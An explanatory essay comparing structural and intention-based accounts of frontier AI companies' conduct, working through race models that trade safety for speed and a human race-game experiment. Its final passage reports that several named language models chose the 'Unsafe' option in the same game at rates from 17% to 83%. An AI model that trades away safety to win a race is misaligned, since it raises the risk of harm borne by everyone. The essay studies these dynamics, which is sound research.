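# How far compute distribution and structural incentives predict AI developers' strategic behaviour

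## Two ways to explain what an AI company does

A handful of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. They decide how much to test a model before releasing it, when to release it, whether to let others copy it and whether to slow down when a danger appears. Observers explain these decisions in two ways. A structural account explains them by the company's resources, rivals and payoffs, without modelling what its leaders personally want or believe. An intention-based account explains them by the aims and beliefs of the people who make them.

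Which explanation is right affects how to change a company's behaviour. If position settles most decisions, a more cautious chief executive will change little, and the position itself has to change, for instance through a law that binds every company. Who runs the company and which arguments reach that person matter a great deal if aims and beliefs settle most decisions.

### One release, explained twice

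In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, which spends extra computation working through a problem before it answers. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same kind. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) uses the two releases to show how quickly knowledge leaks between developers. OpenAI disclosed little about its method, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked at scale and turned their effort towards it.

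Explaining R1 from DeepSeek's position requires a few terms. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models. Because chips differ in power, analysts often measure compute in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, so a newer chip that does three times the work counts as three. Training uses a very large body of data to adjust a model's parameters, or weights, which are the billions of numbers that determine its output. Inference means running the finished model to answer users. A chip serving customers cannot train the next model at the same time, so a company short of compute has to balance current income against the capability of future models.

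A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Some developers publish a model's trained weights, as DeepSeek did with R1, so that others can run and modify the model on their own machines. Such models are usually called "open-weight". Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, as OpenAI did with o1.

R1 looks close to inevitable when explained by DeepSeek's position, without reference to who runs the company. American developers had better access to chips and to the capital needed to train frontier models. Arbel and Tokson argue that much of the American lead before o1 came from those advantages, and that o1 shifted competition towards algorithms, where Chinese developers could innovate. A company with fewer chips and customers than its rivals gains from matching them soon, while the comparison still draws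 attention, and it gives up little revenue by publishing weights.

The intention-based explanation starts with what DeepSeek's leaders wanted. They may have wanted to build human-level AI and believed that reasoning models were the way to do it. They may also have valued openness for its own sake, or wanted to show that a Chinese company could keep up with OpenAI. Other leaders with the same chips might have kept the model private, since DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, that could have used the model itself. But if DeepSeek's leaders did have these aims, their wishes and the company's position would have led to the same decision, so R1 gives no reason to prefer one explanation over the other.

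### Where structural explanation comes from

The structural approach is much older than the AI industry. Its best-known version in political science is Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). States with different ideologies, constitutions and leaders behave alike in some respects, and Waltz inferred that constraints must be acting on them. He defined a political structure by its ordering principle, how functions are divided among its units, and how capabilities are distributed among them. In world politics the ordering principle is anarchy, the absence of any authority above states. States all perform much the same functions, so the distribution of capabilities is the element that varies from one period to another. In this theory, structure affects states' behaviour indirectly, through competition among them and their socialisation into common habits.

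Waltz's theory is easy to apply to AI, with compute, money and model quality in place of military capabilities, and the number of frontier developers in place of the number of great powers. His assumption of anarchy fits badly, though, because companies have governments and courts above them. Waltz treated anarchy as the standing condition of international life, whereas a legislature could limit the pace of AI development.

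Economists reached structural explanation from a different starting point. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that firms cannot choose the action with the highest profit when the future is uncertain, because each action has a range of possible outcomes and the ranges overlap. Yet only firms that make profits survive, however they made their choices. In Alchian's illustration, travellers leave Chicago on roads chosen at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will be a day later without knowing anything about the travellers.

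Milton Friedman made the same idea a rule of method in a 1953 essay. *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, an edited volume, describes the essay as the most cited and most controversial piece of writing on method in twentieth-century economics. Friedman wrote that an expert billiard player makes shots as if he had solved the equations of motion, and that firms behave as if they had calculated the course with the highest expected return, although neither does the calculations. He argued that the realism of the assumption didn't matter because a theory should be judged by its predictions.

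Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, brought this way of thinking to AI policy. Analysts had been sorting AI risks into misuse and accidents. Both categories focus on the last step before a harm, and on a single person or system whose better behaviour would have prevented it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume instead that in many situations the level of risk would stay roughly the same even if one agent behaved differently. They use the example of an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

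This is a claim about total risk, which is easily confused with a claim about each company's freedom to act. If one developer pauses while four others carry on, the danger may hardly change, even though that developer was free to pause.

### Selection and incentive

Structural explanations rely on two mechanisms, selection and incentives, which writers on AI often conflate. Under selection, companies that do not maximise lose their funding and drop out, so those that remain behave like maximisers. Under incentives, leaders see the payoffs they face and respond to them.

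An example from Alchian shows how selection explanations differ from incentive explanations. Suppose wages rise and every businessman says he has not adjusted his workforce. All of them may be telling the truth. Firms that already happened to use less labour now have lower costs than their rivals and a better chance of survival, so after a few years the average firm uses less labour even though no firm has changed. Selection therefore predicts the make-up of a population but not what any given member will decide. Interviews with leaders cannot refute a selection explanation, since it does not depend on their reasons. An incentive explanation does predict individual decisions, and it fails if the leaders did not notice the payoffs or did not care about them.

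The selection argument, applied to frontier AI, rests on developers' dependence on investors and suppliers of compute. A new developer cannot pay for frontier training out of early sales, so it needs money and chips from others, who expect a return. A company that let caution cut deeply into its prospects would find it harder to raise more money. Its researchers would leave for better-equipped rivals, and another company would take its place. On this argument, even the leaders who care most about safety must maximise profit or be replaced at the frontier by people who will.

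The argument has a weakness that is apparent in Friedman's own wording. He allowed that a business that fails to act like a maximiser can survive if it receives resources from outside, and frontier developers have funded much of their growth this way. Their survival has so far depended less on realised profit, which is Alchian's criterion, than on investors' expectations of profit. An investor who thinks a reputation for safety will win customers, or who simply shares a founder's aims, will keep alive a company that a stricter market would have removed. Alchian also imagined thousands of travellers, but only a handful of companies are at the frontier, so a single unusual backer can change the make-up of the whole group.

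Incentives can shape what a company does even if no company fails. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe how an Uber self-driving car killed a person in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. This explanation is structural because most engineers in that position would have felt the same pressure. It still relies on the engineers' fears and beliefs, but unlike in an intention-based account, the analyst infers these from the engineers' position and does not need to ask what was peculiar to them as individuals.

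Companies can also come to behave alike through imitation, without any being eliminated and with very little calculation. Alchian observed that when nobody knows what will work, firms copy whatever has visibly succeeded. After DeepSeek released R1, Meta, which had been publishing its own open-weight models, reportedly set up engineering "war rooms" to work out DeepSeek's techniques. Similar conduct across the industry is therefore weak evidence that competition compelled it, since some companies may only have been copying others.

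### When position should be enough

In 1972 the philosopher of economics Spiro Latsis gave the name "situational determinism" to the extreme view that a firm's circumstances fix its behaviour, as Mäki recounts in *Method and Appraisal in Economics, 1976-2006*. On this view, the firm is in a single-exit situation, where every option but one leads to failure, so its motives make no difference to the choice. A person in a burning room with one door leaves by the door, whatever their character. In a multiple-exit situation, where more than one option avoids failure, the choice also depends on the actor's psychology, organisation and way of reaching decisions. Latsis criticised situational determinism, which he thought had stopped producing new predictions, and recommended a rival programme of studying how firms work internally. Mäki thinks economics has since moved in that direction, though he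 adds that one of the models Latsis had criticised later proved fruitful.

A company often seems to have a single exit because of how its options are described. If the only options listed are "release the model" and "fall behind", the company has one way out. It has four if the list also includes "release it to selected customers", "release it three months later with better safeguards" and "release a weaker version". Someone who wants to argue that a company had no choice can usually make the case by leaving options off the list, and company leaders are tempted to do the same.

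Debra Satz and John Ferejohn gave a more usable criterion in a 1994 article, which Protevi (2016) summarises in *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn*. Rational choice theory, which treats people as choosing the best means to their ends, does poorly as psychology. Satz and Ferejohn hold that it succeeds when people's environment explains their behaviour. It is most credible under scarcity, when choice is severely constrained. Political parties are much more predictable than individual voters because parties compete for something scarce and an analyst can infer their interests from their situation. The same holds for firms in competitive markets, and the pattern of behaviour persists even if the individuals are replaced.

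By this criterion, a developer's position should predict its behaviour best when it depends on the next round of funding and has close rivals. Position should predict less about a company that funds its AI work from a large, profitable older business, because it can lose money for years on a project its leaders like. A developer well ahead of its rivals also has room to choose, at least until they catch up.

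Knowing that an actor is constrained is not enough to predict how it will behave. One of Satz and Ferejohn's examples is James Scott's study of peasants at the edge of starvation, who avoid risk because one bad harvest would ruin them. Similar pressure could lead an AI company to take risks. If its leaders believe that falling behind would ruin the company, a hasty release may look like the safe course. The prediction depends on what counts as failure, which for a company at the frontier is partly a matter of judgement.

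A company's position may also be better at explaining why a pattern of behaviour persists than why it began. *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes* (Pettit, 2000) defends explanations of this kind, which show why a pattern is robust without necessarily showing why it arose. For example, a founder's private ambition could lead a company to begin developing AI rapidly, and competition could then ensure that it soon sped up again whenever it slowed down. Both accounts would be correct, since ambition would explain why the rapid development began and competition would explain why it continued.

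### How rivals see one another

Wendt (1992), writing in the same field as Waltz, raises a deeper objection in *Anarchy is what States Make of it*. He accepts that states compete and look after themselves, but denies that anarchy and the distribution of power explain why. He writes that Waltz's definition of structure "predicts little about state behavior". It cannot be used to predict whether two states will be friends or enemies, or whether they will recognise each other's sovereignty. American military power has a different meaning for Canada than for Cuba, though the two countries stand in a similar structural position towards the United States. British missiles did not alarm the United States as Soviet missiles did. States respond to another state's power according to what they take that state to be, and they form that view through their dealings with one another.

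Defenders of Waltz's theory respond by appealing again to selection. They argue that states that fail to look after themselves will not last. How well this argument applies to AI companies depends on how much restraint hurts them in the market.

Wendt also draws on a distinction in Waltz's earlier work between permissive and efficient causes. Anarchy permits war because nothing prevents it, but some state still has to attack before the others need to defend themselves. The parallel in AI is racing, which means developing as fast as resources allow because a rival might otherwise get ahead. Racing is possible because no common rule limits the development speed of every frontier developer at once, but the lack of such a rule does not force any company to start. One company's aims may start a race that the others then have to join because of their position, and an observer who looks only at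 the companies that joined later will always find the structural account confirmed.

Beliefs about rivals can produce the situation they describe. Arbel and Tokson argue that when the United States or China invests, the other government sees aggression and invests in turn, and each round then serves as proof that the race is real. Two companies that consider each other reckless could escalate in the same way. With the same chips and customers, they might have agreed on a slower schedule if they had trusted each other. Formal race models make some of this precise by specifying what each side knows and what it could win or lose.

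### A test for particular decisions

Both accounts can explain a decision such as the release of R1, so an analyst needs to find cases where they predict different decisions. The analyst can proceed in four steps.

1. Write down what the company's position predicts, using its compute, money, model quality, rivals and payoffs as they stood before the decision.
2. Write down what its leaders' stated aims predict, from what they said before the decision.
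3. Look for decisions where the two predictions differ, and see which one the company followed.
4. Check whether a rival in a similar position acted differently.

Suppose that a developer's position favours selling a new model to everyone, but its leaders have said for years that they would hold back a model with dangerous abilities. If the company develops such a model and sells it widely, that supports the structural account. If it holds the model back, giving up money, speed or market share when its position did not force it to, that supports the intention-based account. This second outcome is called costly restraint. Comparing the company with a similar rival guards against misjudging what its position forced it to do. If a rival with about the same compute and customers did the opposite, position alone cannot have determined the choice.

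Every step requires judgment. Leaders state aims partly to attract staff, customers and friendly regulators, so a broken promise may show that competition overcame a sincere aim or that the aim was never sincere. Arbel and Tokson note that the idea of a national race can put real pressure on developers, but can equally give those that neglect safety a convenient excuse. A company that says its rivals leave it no choice may therefore still have other options. Every comparison between companies is also open to dispute, because no two are in quite the same position.

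Whether an explanation comes before or after the outcome matters more than any of this, because a structural story is very easy to write once the outcome is known. If DeepSeek had waited a year before releasing R1, a commentator could have pointed to its shortage of chips. If it had kept the weights secret, the commentator could have said that a company with a rare asset protects it. Since DeepSeek's position seems to explain each of these outcomes, it didn't predict any of them. Explanations based on intentions have the same problem, because one can think of a motive for any act.

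Looking only at survivors misleads in a similar way. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off to toss coins, and each pair plays until the two players are level again. At one toss a second, eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, by luck alone. Someone who saw only those pairs might think they had a method. Similarly, today's leading AI companies all moved fast, but this does not show that moving fast was necessary unless we also know how many others moved fast and failed, and whether anyone with comparable resources tried going slowly.

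Friedman cared little whether a theory's assumptions were realistic, but he insisted that a hypothesis include a statement of where it works. The formula for falling bodies, for example, works for a compact ball dropped from a roof but fails for a feather. A structural account of AI companies should likewise specify which companies it covers, how much pressure they must be under, and what payoffs they face. The payoffs are the easiest part to adjust after the fact. When a company gives up revenue for the sake of safety, a determined structuralist can reply that it did so to gain a good reputation, and that its position favoured restraint all along. This reply is sometimes correct, but it counts as evidence only if the analyst had put a value on reputation before the company acted, and had expected a rival in the same position to give up some revenue for reputation too.

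## What race models predict from resources and rivalry

Race models express the structural account mathematically. A modeller gives each company some resources, some rivals and a payoff for every outcome, then works out what a company that maximises its payoff would do. The solution is usually a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no company can gain by changing only its own. In the models below, no company runs out of money and drops out, so these models rely on incentives rather than selection.

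Race models have an advantage over structural explanations written after the event because they state the payoffs explicitly. Readers can see which numbers determine the result and ask where they come from. Some of these numbers describe a company's position, while others describe what its leaders want or believe.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

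Each team draws its capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Capability mostly decides the race when μ is large. As μ shrinks, the teams become about equally capable, and a team can gain more by skimping on safety. The only equilibrium near μ = 0 is for every team to take no precautions.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

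In the simplest case, there are n teams, and none knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose they all choose the same safety level s, and one considers cutting its level by a tiny amount ε.

1. The cut raises the team's chance of winning by ε/μ.
2. Winning, compared with letting a rival win, is worth s × e, because the winning project succeeds with probability s and the team prefers its own success by e. The expected gain is therefore εse/μ.
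3. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The expected loss is ε/n.
4. Gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). If that comes to more than 1, the teams take full precautions.

The probability of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), so it rises with the number of teams and with enmity. Armstrong and colleagues also solved two cases in which the teams know more. The table applies their formulas to μ = 2.

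| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Extra teams raise the danger in every row, but they can lower it in other cases. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and with many teams the winner is unlikely to be weak. If skill matters enough, extra teams therefore reduce the danger. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five.

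### What rivals know about each other

The danger also grows down each column of the table, as the teams learn more. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, but it must keep its safety low enough that the runner-up has no reason to overtake it. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ in capability and chooses safety s. To overtake, the runner-up would have to lower its safety to s − Δ, which would be both its probability of success and its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, so this is the highest safety the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake.

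This predicts that, among real companies, a leader with a comfortable margin will be cautious and two close rivals will both be reckless, regardless of who runs the companies.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, reached a different conclusion about information. Companies that learn each other's capabilities may find they are far apart and compete less, or find they are close and cut safety drastically. Across these possibilities, the paper found public knowledge less risky than private knowledge, except when the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead makes victory very likely. A draft, *Information Hazards in AI Races*, adds that more decisive races are at least as dangerous as less decisive ones under most parameter values. Much of the disagreement comes from the 2013 model's assumption that the highest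 score always wins, which makes the race as decisive as possible. Applying either result to AI companies requires knowing how much a small lead is worth in the market.

### A preference inside a structural model

Capability, the number of teams and what they know are all part of a team's position, but enmity is not, at least as Armstrong and colleagues describe it. In their model, halving enmity among five teams that know nobody's capability cuts the probability of disaster from 60% to 20%, with the teams' resources and rivals unchanged. Their suggestions for lowering enmity include building trust, merging projects and agreeing on common aims, so they treat it as an attitude that people can change. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which extends the model to companies that promise in advance to share extreme profits, likewise uses enmity to represent the companies' preferences.

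A structuralist can reply that the market determines e. If the winner takes every customer, a rival's success is worth nothing to a company, even if the company bears the rival no ill will, so e is 1. If the losers can still sell a good product, e is lower. An analyst could then estimate e from market shares, without knowing how anyone at the company feels about the rival.

The reply works for companies that care only about money. But a founder who believes that one rival would misuse powerful AI has another reason to fear that rival winning, and may not mind losing to someone else. Wendt makes the same point about British and Soviet missiles. The 2013 model cannot represent such a founder because it gives every pair of teams the same level of enmity, e.

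### Why companies might race towards a bad bet

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives resources a larger role. In its model, companies compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which delays AGI but lowers the risk that it ends in catastrophe once it arrives. When more companies share a fixed pool of resources, the industry puts more of that pool into speed, and the risk of catastrophe on arrival rises.

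In the model, a company can expect to gain from achieving AGI until the number of companies passes a critical level. The expected value is negative above that level, but the companies race anyway. In an account of the work from the University of Chicago's school of public policy (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

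Suppose, using invented numbers, that AGI is worth 100 to the first of two companies to build it and nothing to the other, and that each would lose 300 in a catastrophe. The probability of catastrophe is 30% whichever company wins. The winner can expect 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300, or −20, so both companies would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if a rival is going to build it regardless, a company that stays out can expect −90, while one that joins the race with an even chance of winning can expect 0.5 × 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300, or −55. The same reasoning applies to the rival, so both companies join.

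The −90 appears whether the company joins or stays out, so it doesn't affect the decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) centres a separate model on this cancellation. In that model, fear of coming second leads both sides to race.

The cancellation assumes that the company's own entry adds nothing to the danger. If a second racer raised the probability of catastrophe from 30% to 45%, joining would be worth 0.55 × 50 − 0.45 × 300, or about −108, and the company would do better to stay out. Leaders who say that AGI will arrive with or without them are taking a position on how much their entry adds to the danger. Some may think their own company is the most careful, so joining could even seem to lower the danger. Two companies with the same chips and customers could therefore make opposite choices because their leaders judged their own effect on the danger differently.

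According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources per company always bring AGI sooner, but they raise the risk of catastrophe when the number of companies is above the critical number and can lower it when the number is below. UChicago Harris explains that the risk can fall because extra resources let developers spend more on safety alongside capability. An analyst therefore needs to know how many serious rivals a company faces, as well as how much compute it has, to predict whether more compute would make it more or less careful.

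The same model offers a structural explanation for why some AI leaders call for regulation while investing billions of dollars in development. Bueno de Mesquita points out that a company may support industry-wide rules because they relieve it of the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep pace. A public-spirited leader would call for the same rules, so we can't tell from the call alone whether structural incentives or good intentions explain it.

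### The price of a month's delay

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) derives how much risk a company would have to remove before it agreed to slow down. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses a fixed share of its compute for research on stronger models. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Every company's compute doubles every six months, however fast it develops AI.

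The hazard is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe, such as losing control of an AI, occurs. It rises as models become more capable and improve faster, and it falls as safety researchers learn more. The monthly hazards add up to the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e<sup>−H</sup>, where e is the mathematical constant, not enmity. A probability of 75% corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39.

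An extra month of delay lets safety knowledge build up before the most dangerous stage, but it also adds a month of exposure to models that already exist. Gan calls the net reduction in cumulative hazard the value of a month, V. A V of 1% means that one more month of delay lowers cumulative hazard by 0.01. If safety researchers learned nothing as time passed, V would be negative in the calibrated model, and even companies under a common rule would gain nothing by slowing down.

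A company that survives the takeoff period is worth B, plus a prize Π if it wins commercial leadership. It discounts later payoffs at a monthly rate r. The prize's share of the N companies' combined worth is π = Π/(Π + NB). Each month that a company arrives ahead of a rival multiplies its odds of winning the prize over that rival by e<sup>κ</sup>, so κ measures how much being early matters. At κ = 0 the prize is a lottery, and at a very high κ the first company to arrive is almost certain to win.

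Now suppose all N companies are level and one considers arriving slightly earlier. The amounts below are per month saved.

1. The company's own models carry one Nth of the industry's hazard, so speeding up adds V/N to the hazard that threatens its stake. A catastrophe would destroy its rivals' stakes too, but the company doesn't count their loss.
2. It receives its payoff sooner, which is worth r.
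3. Its chance of winning the prize rises by κ(N − 1)/N². As a proportion of its whole expected payoff, this gain is worth κ(N − 1)π/N.
4. In equilibrium the cost equals the gains, so V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

The right-hand side, Nr + κ(N − 1)π, is the company's hurdle, the minimum hazard that another month of delay must remove for the company to accept it.

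Under a common rule, every company moves at the same pace, so one of them wins the prize whatever the pace, and speed gives none of them an advantage. The calculation also includes the danger to all of them, and the hurdle reduces to r.

The difference between the two hurdles has two parts. The first, (N − 1)r, comes from the hazard externality, the part of the catastrophe risk from a company's speed that falls on others and that the company therefore ignores. The second, κ(N − 1)π, comes from the contest. For three companies, Gan sets r at 0.25% a month, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5. The hurdle is then about 8.3% a month, made up of 0.25 percentage points for discounting, 0.50 for the hazard externality and 7.5 for the contest. Under a common rule, the hurdle is 0.25% a month, about one thirty-third as much.

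With the prize fixed at three times B, π is 0.6 for two companies and about 0.43 for four. The same formula then gives these hurdles, with the outcomes that Gan calculated for each case:

| | Two companies | Three companies | Four companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting, % a month | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Hazard externality, % a month | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Contest, % a month | 4.5 | 7.5 | 9.6 |
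| Hurdle, % a month | 5.0 | 8.3 | 10.6 |
| Compute spent on capability research | 11% | 50% | 95% |
| Length of takeoff period, months | 27.7 | 18 | 14.6 |
| Probability of catastrophe | 53% | 75% | 81% |

The 95% is the maximum, since the other 5% goes to safety research. Under a common rule, three companies would put only 0.06% of their compute into capability research. The takeoff period would last 69 months and the probability of catastrophe would fall to 6%. This rule would nearly halt capability research, but the best rule that delays arrival by at most 12 months would leave the probability at 47%.

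### Does another rival make the race worse?

Most of these models predict that it does, but the prediction can depend on how a model assigns hazard to companies. The table above assumes that a new company takes over part of a fixed industry hazard, so each company takes less account of the danger from its own speed as the number of companies grows. Gan also tries assuming that every company brings the same amount of hazard with it. The hurdle is then about 7.5% for two companies, 8.3% for three and 8.0% for four, so a fourth company makes the others slightly less eager to race. The total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, up to five companies, because there are more sources of danger.

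Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reached nearly the opposite result from his later paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda. In his model, players compete by engaging in an unsafe activity, and they endanger everyone's survival if they exceed an unknown threshold. The danger requires at least two competitors, but adding more reduces recklessness. All players choose the same level of activity even if they value the prize differently, and only the most reckless player determines which levels can be an equilibrium.

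If Polborn's model describes AI, position strongly influences how most companies behave, since the cautious ones end up acting like the others. But to predict how they all behave, an analyst would need to know how much one particular company wants to win.

### A model fitted to the racing it explains

The value of a month in Gan's model, 8.3%, follows from an assumption that three racing companies put half their compute into capability research. Discounting and the hazard externality account for only 0.75 percentage points of this value, so Gan chose κ to make the contest supply the remaining 7.5. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be if companies behaved this way for these reasons, but it gives no independent evidence that they do.

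The other main inputs are also judgements. The 18-month takeoff, the three companies and the 75% probability of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan presents the numbers as a scenario, not as estimates of any company's capabilities or of the actual risk.

The results are very sensitive to κ. At the fitted value, a year's head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 2.5. If being early matters half as much, companies put 8% of their compute into capability research instead of 50%, and the probability of catastrophe drops from 75% to 49%. If it matters twice as much, they put in the maximum of 95%. Nobody has measured κ for AI companies. In principle it depends on customers, such as how easily they switch to a better model that arrives later. But a company's decision depends on what its leaders believe about κ, and leaders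 who expect the first company to win the whole market will race harder than leaders who expect customers to switch.

The share of the racing that the contest explains also depends on which force Gan removes first. If he removes the contest first, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule. If he removes the hazard externality first, the probability falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39% of the gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A company that counts only a third of the danger from its speed acts as if every reward for speed, including the prize, were three times as large. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap.

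The contest matters less at a 25% probability of catastrophe, the lower value Gan considers. The racing hurdle is 1.7% a month, about seven times the hurdle under a common rule. The gap between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. Removing the contest closes 69% of that smaller gap if Gan removes it first and 20% if he removes it second, an average of 44%, so the hazard externality explains more of the racing than the contest does.

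If the probability of disaster from a full-speed takeoff is below about 11.8%, companies would put more than half their compute into capability research even if being first won no prize. At 10%, a month of delay at the racing pace removes only 0.63% of hazard, less than the 0.75% needed to make the delay worthwhile given discounting and the hazard externality. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10% for the danger from AI in general, but Gan argues that the figure for a full-speed takeoff should be higher.

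This matters more than the headline figure for choosing between the two accounts. A company might put half its compute into capability research because fierce rivalry overrides its leaders' fears, or because its leaders have few fears. Its chips, customers and rivals are the same in both cases. To tell them apart, an observer would need evidence of what the leaders believe about the danger, which a structural account is meant to do without.

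Gan's model also leaves customer revenue during the takeoff period out of the payoffs, so companies never have to earn the money for their next chips. They choose their research share only once, whereas *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms race or pause as a safety threshold rises under a shared risk of disaster. For takeoff periods shorter than about 13 months, Gan found no value of κ that makes the 50% research share an equilibrium.

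The model predicts that if safety research becomes more productive than in the baseline, companies will respond by developing faster. Gan calculates that this cancels between 26 and 34% of the reduction in risk. Companies that used the whole benefit to reduce risk would be acting differently from what their position predicts.

### If everyone published everything

Gan also considers an industry in which every company immediately publishes what it learns about making models more capable. All companies then work from the same frontier, which removes both reasons for racing.

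Full publication removes the contest, because one company's discovery brings every company's arrival forward by the same amount and each wins the prize with probability 1/N. It also removes the hazard externality. When one of N companies does a little more research, it both brings its own arrival forward and raises the shared hazard by one Nth as much as if all of them did. These two factors of 1/N cancel, so the hurdle is r, exactly as under a common rule. Removing only the contest, with frontiers still private, would leave three companies putting 0.33% of their compute into capability research, while full publication brings the average down to 0.06%.

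The result holds only if companies publish everything immediately. A company that publishes three months late has a three-month head start, which brings back part of the contest. Keeping some research secret also gives a company a private reason to speed up again. Foreign rivals can read what companies publish, and Gan leaves their response out of the model. Publishing a finished model's weights, as DeepSeek did with R1, falls well short of full and immediate publication, because the company may have worked in secret until the day of release.

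The proposition describes what would happen if all companies published, but it doesn't explain why any of them would start, since a company with a lead would give away its advantage in the contest. Gan concludes more generally that only measures that change the hurdle slow the race. He therefore expects no slowdown from the voluntary safety audits in the White House accord of September 2026, and only a partial response from rivals when one company restrains itself.

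### People in a race

Race models calculate what a payoff-maximising company would do, but people might behave differently. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested this with a simple race game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 participants through an online platform, 340 of whom completed the experiment. Participants played in pairs, each acting as a company developing a technology.

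In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately, giving 2.4 units instead of 1 if the other player chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the other chose Unsafe. After five rounds, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. When the game ended, the player who had gone further won 100 units, or the two split the prize if they were level.

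At the end of the race, a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in it. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the fraction of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, a player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

The researchers had registered their main hypothesis in advance, which was that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They found no difference. People's attitudes to risk, measured with a choice among gambles before the race, did not predict how often they chose Unsafe. A third group, which the researchers added later with a maximum risk of 10%, differed from the other two by a small to moderate amount.

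The finding in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis that the researchers ran after seeing these results. The clearest pattern was that players who had just chosen Safe were more likely to switch to Unsafe in the next round if their opponent had chosen Unsafe, with the odds rising by a factor of about 1.8.

The evidence on race position is much weaker. In one full version of the statistical model, players who were further behind chose Unsafe more often after a round in which both had played Safe (p = 0.048). In the other full version, which omits the player's first choice in the game, the effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, those further behind were estimated to choose Unsafe less often.

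The game's rules may explain some of the effect. Only winners and players who tied could suffer a setback, so a player too far behind to catch up lost nothing by choosing Unsafe and earned more in each round. A player who was simply calculating payoffs would therefore have taken more risks when behind, even without any fear of falling behind.

These features limit what the experiment can show about AI companies. In the models above, a catastrophe destroys every company's stake, but in the game the setback hit only the player who had taken the risk, so there was no hazard externality. Every player also had a rival, so the results cannot show that rivalry made people act less safely than they would have alone. Companies also have boards, investors, regulators and reputations, and their leaders can talk to each other. The finding about opponents may transfer best, since it depends only on people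 responding to what a rival has just done, but the researchers caution against reading it as cause and effect.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same two-player game to seven language models and compared 420 of their playing records with 340 from the human experiment. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 chose it 33% of the time.

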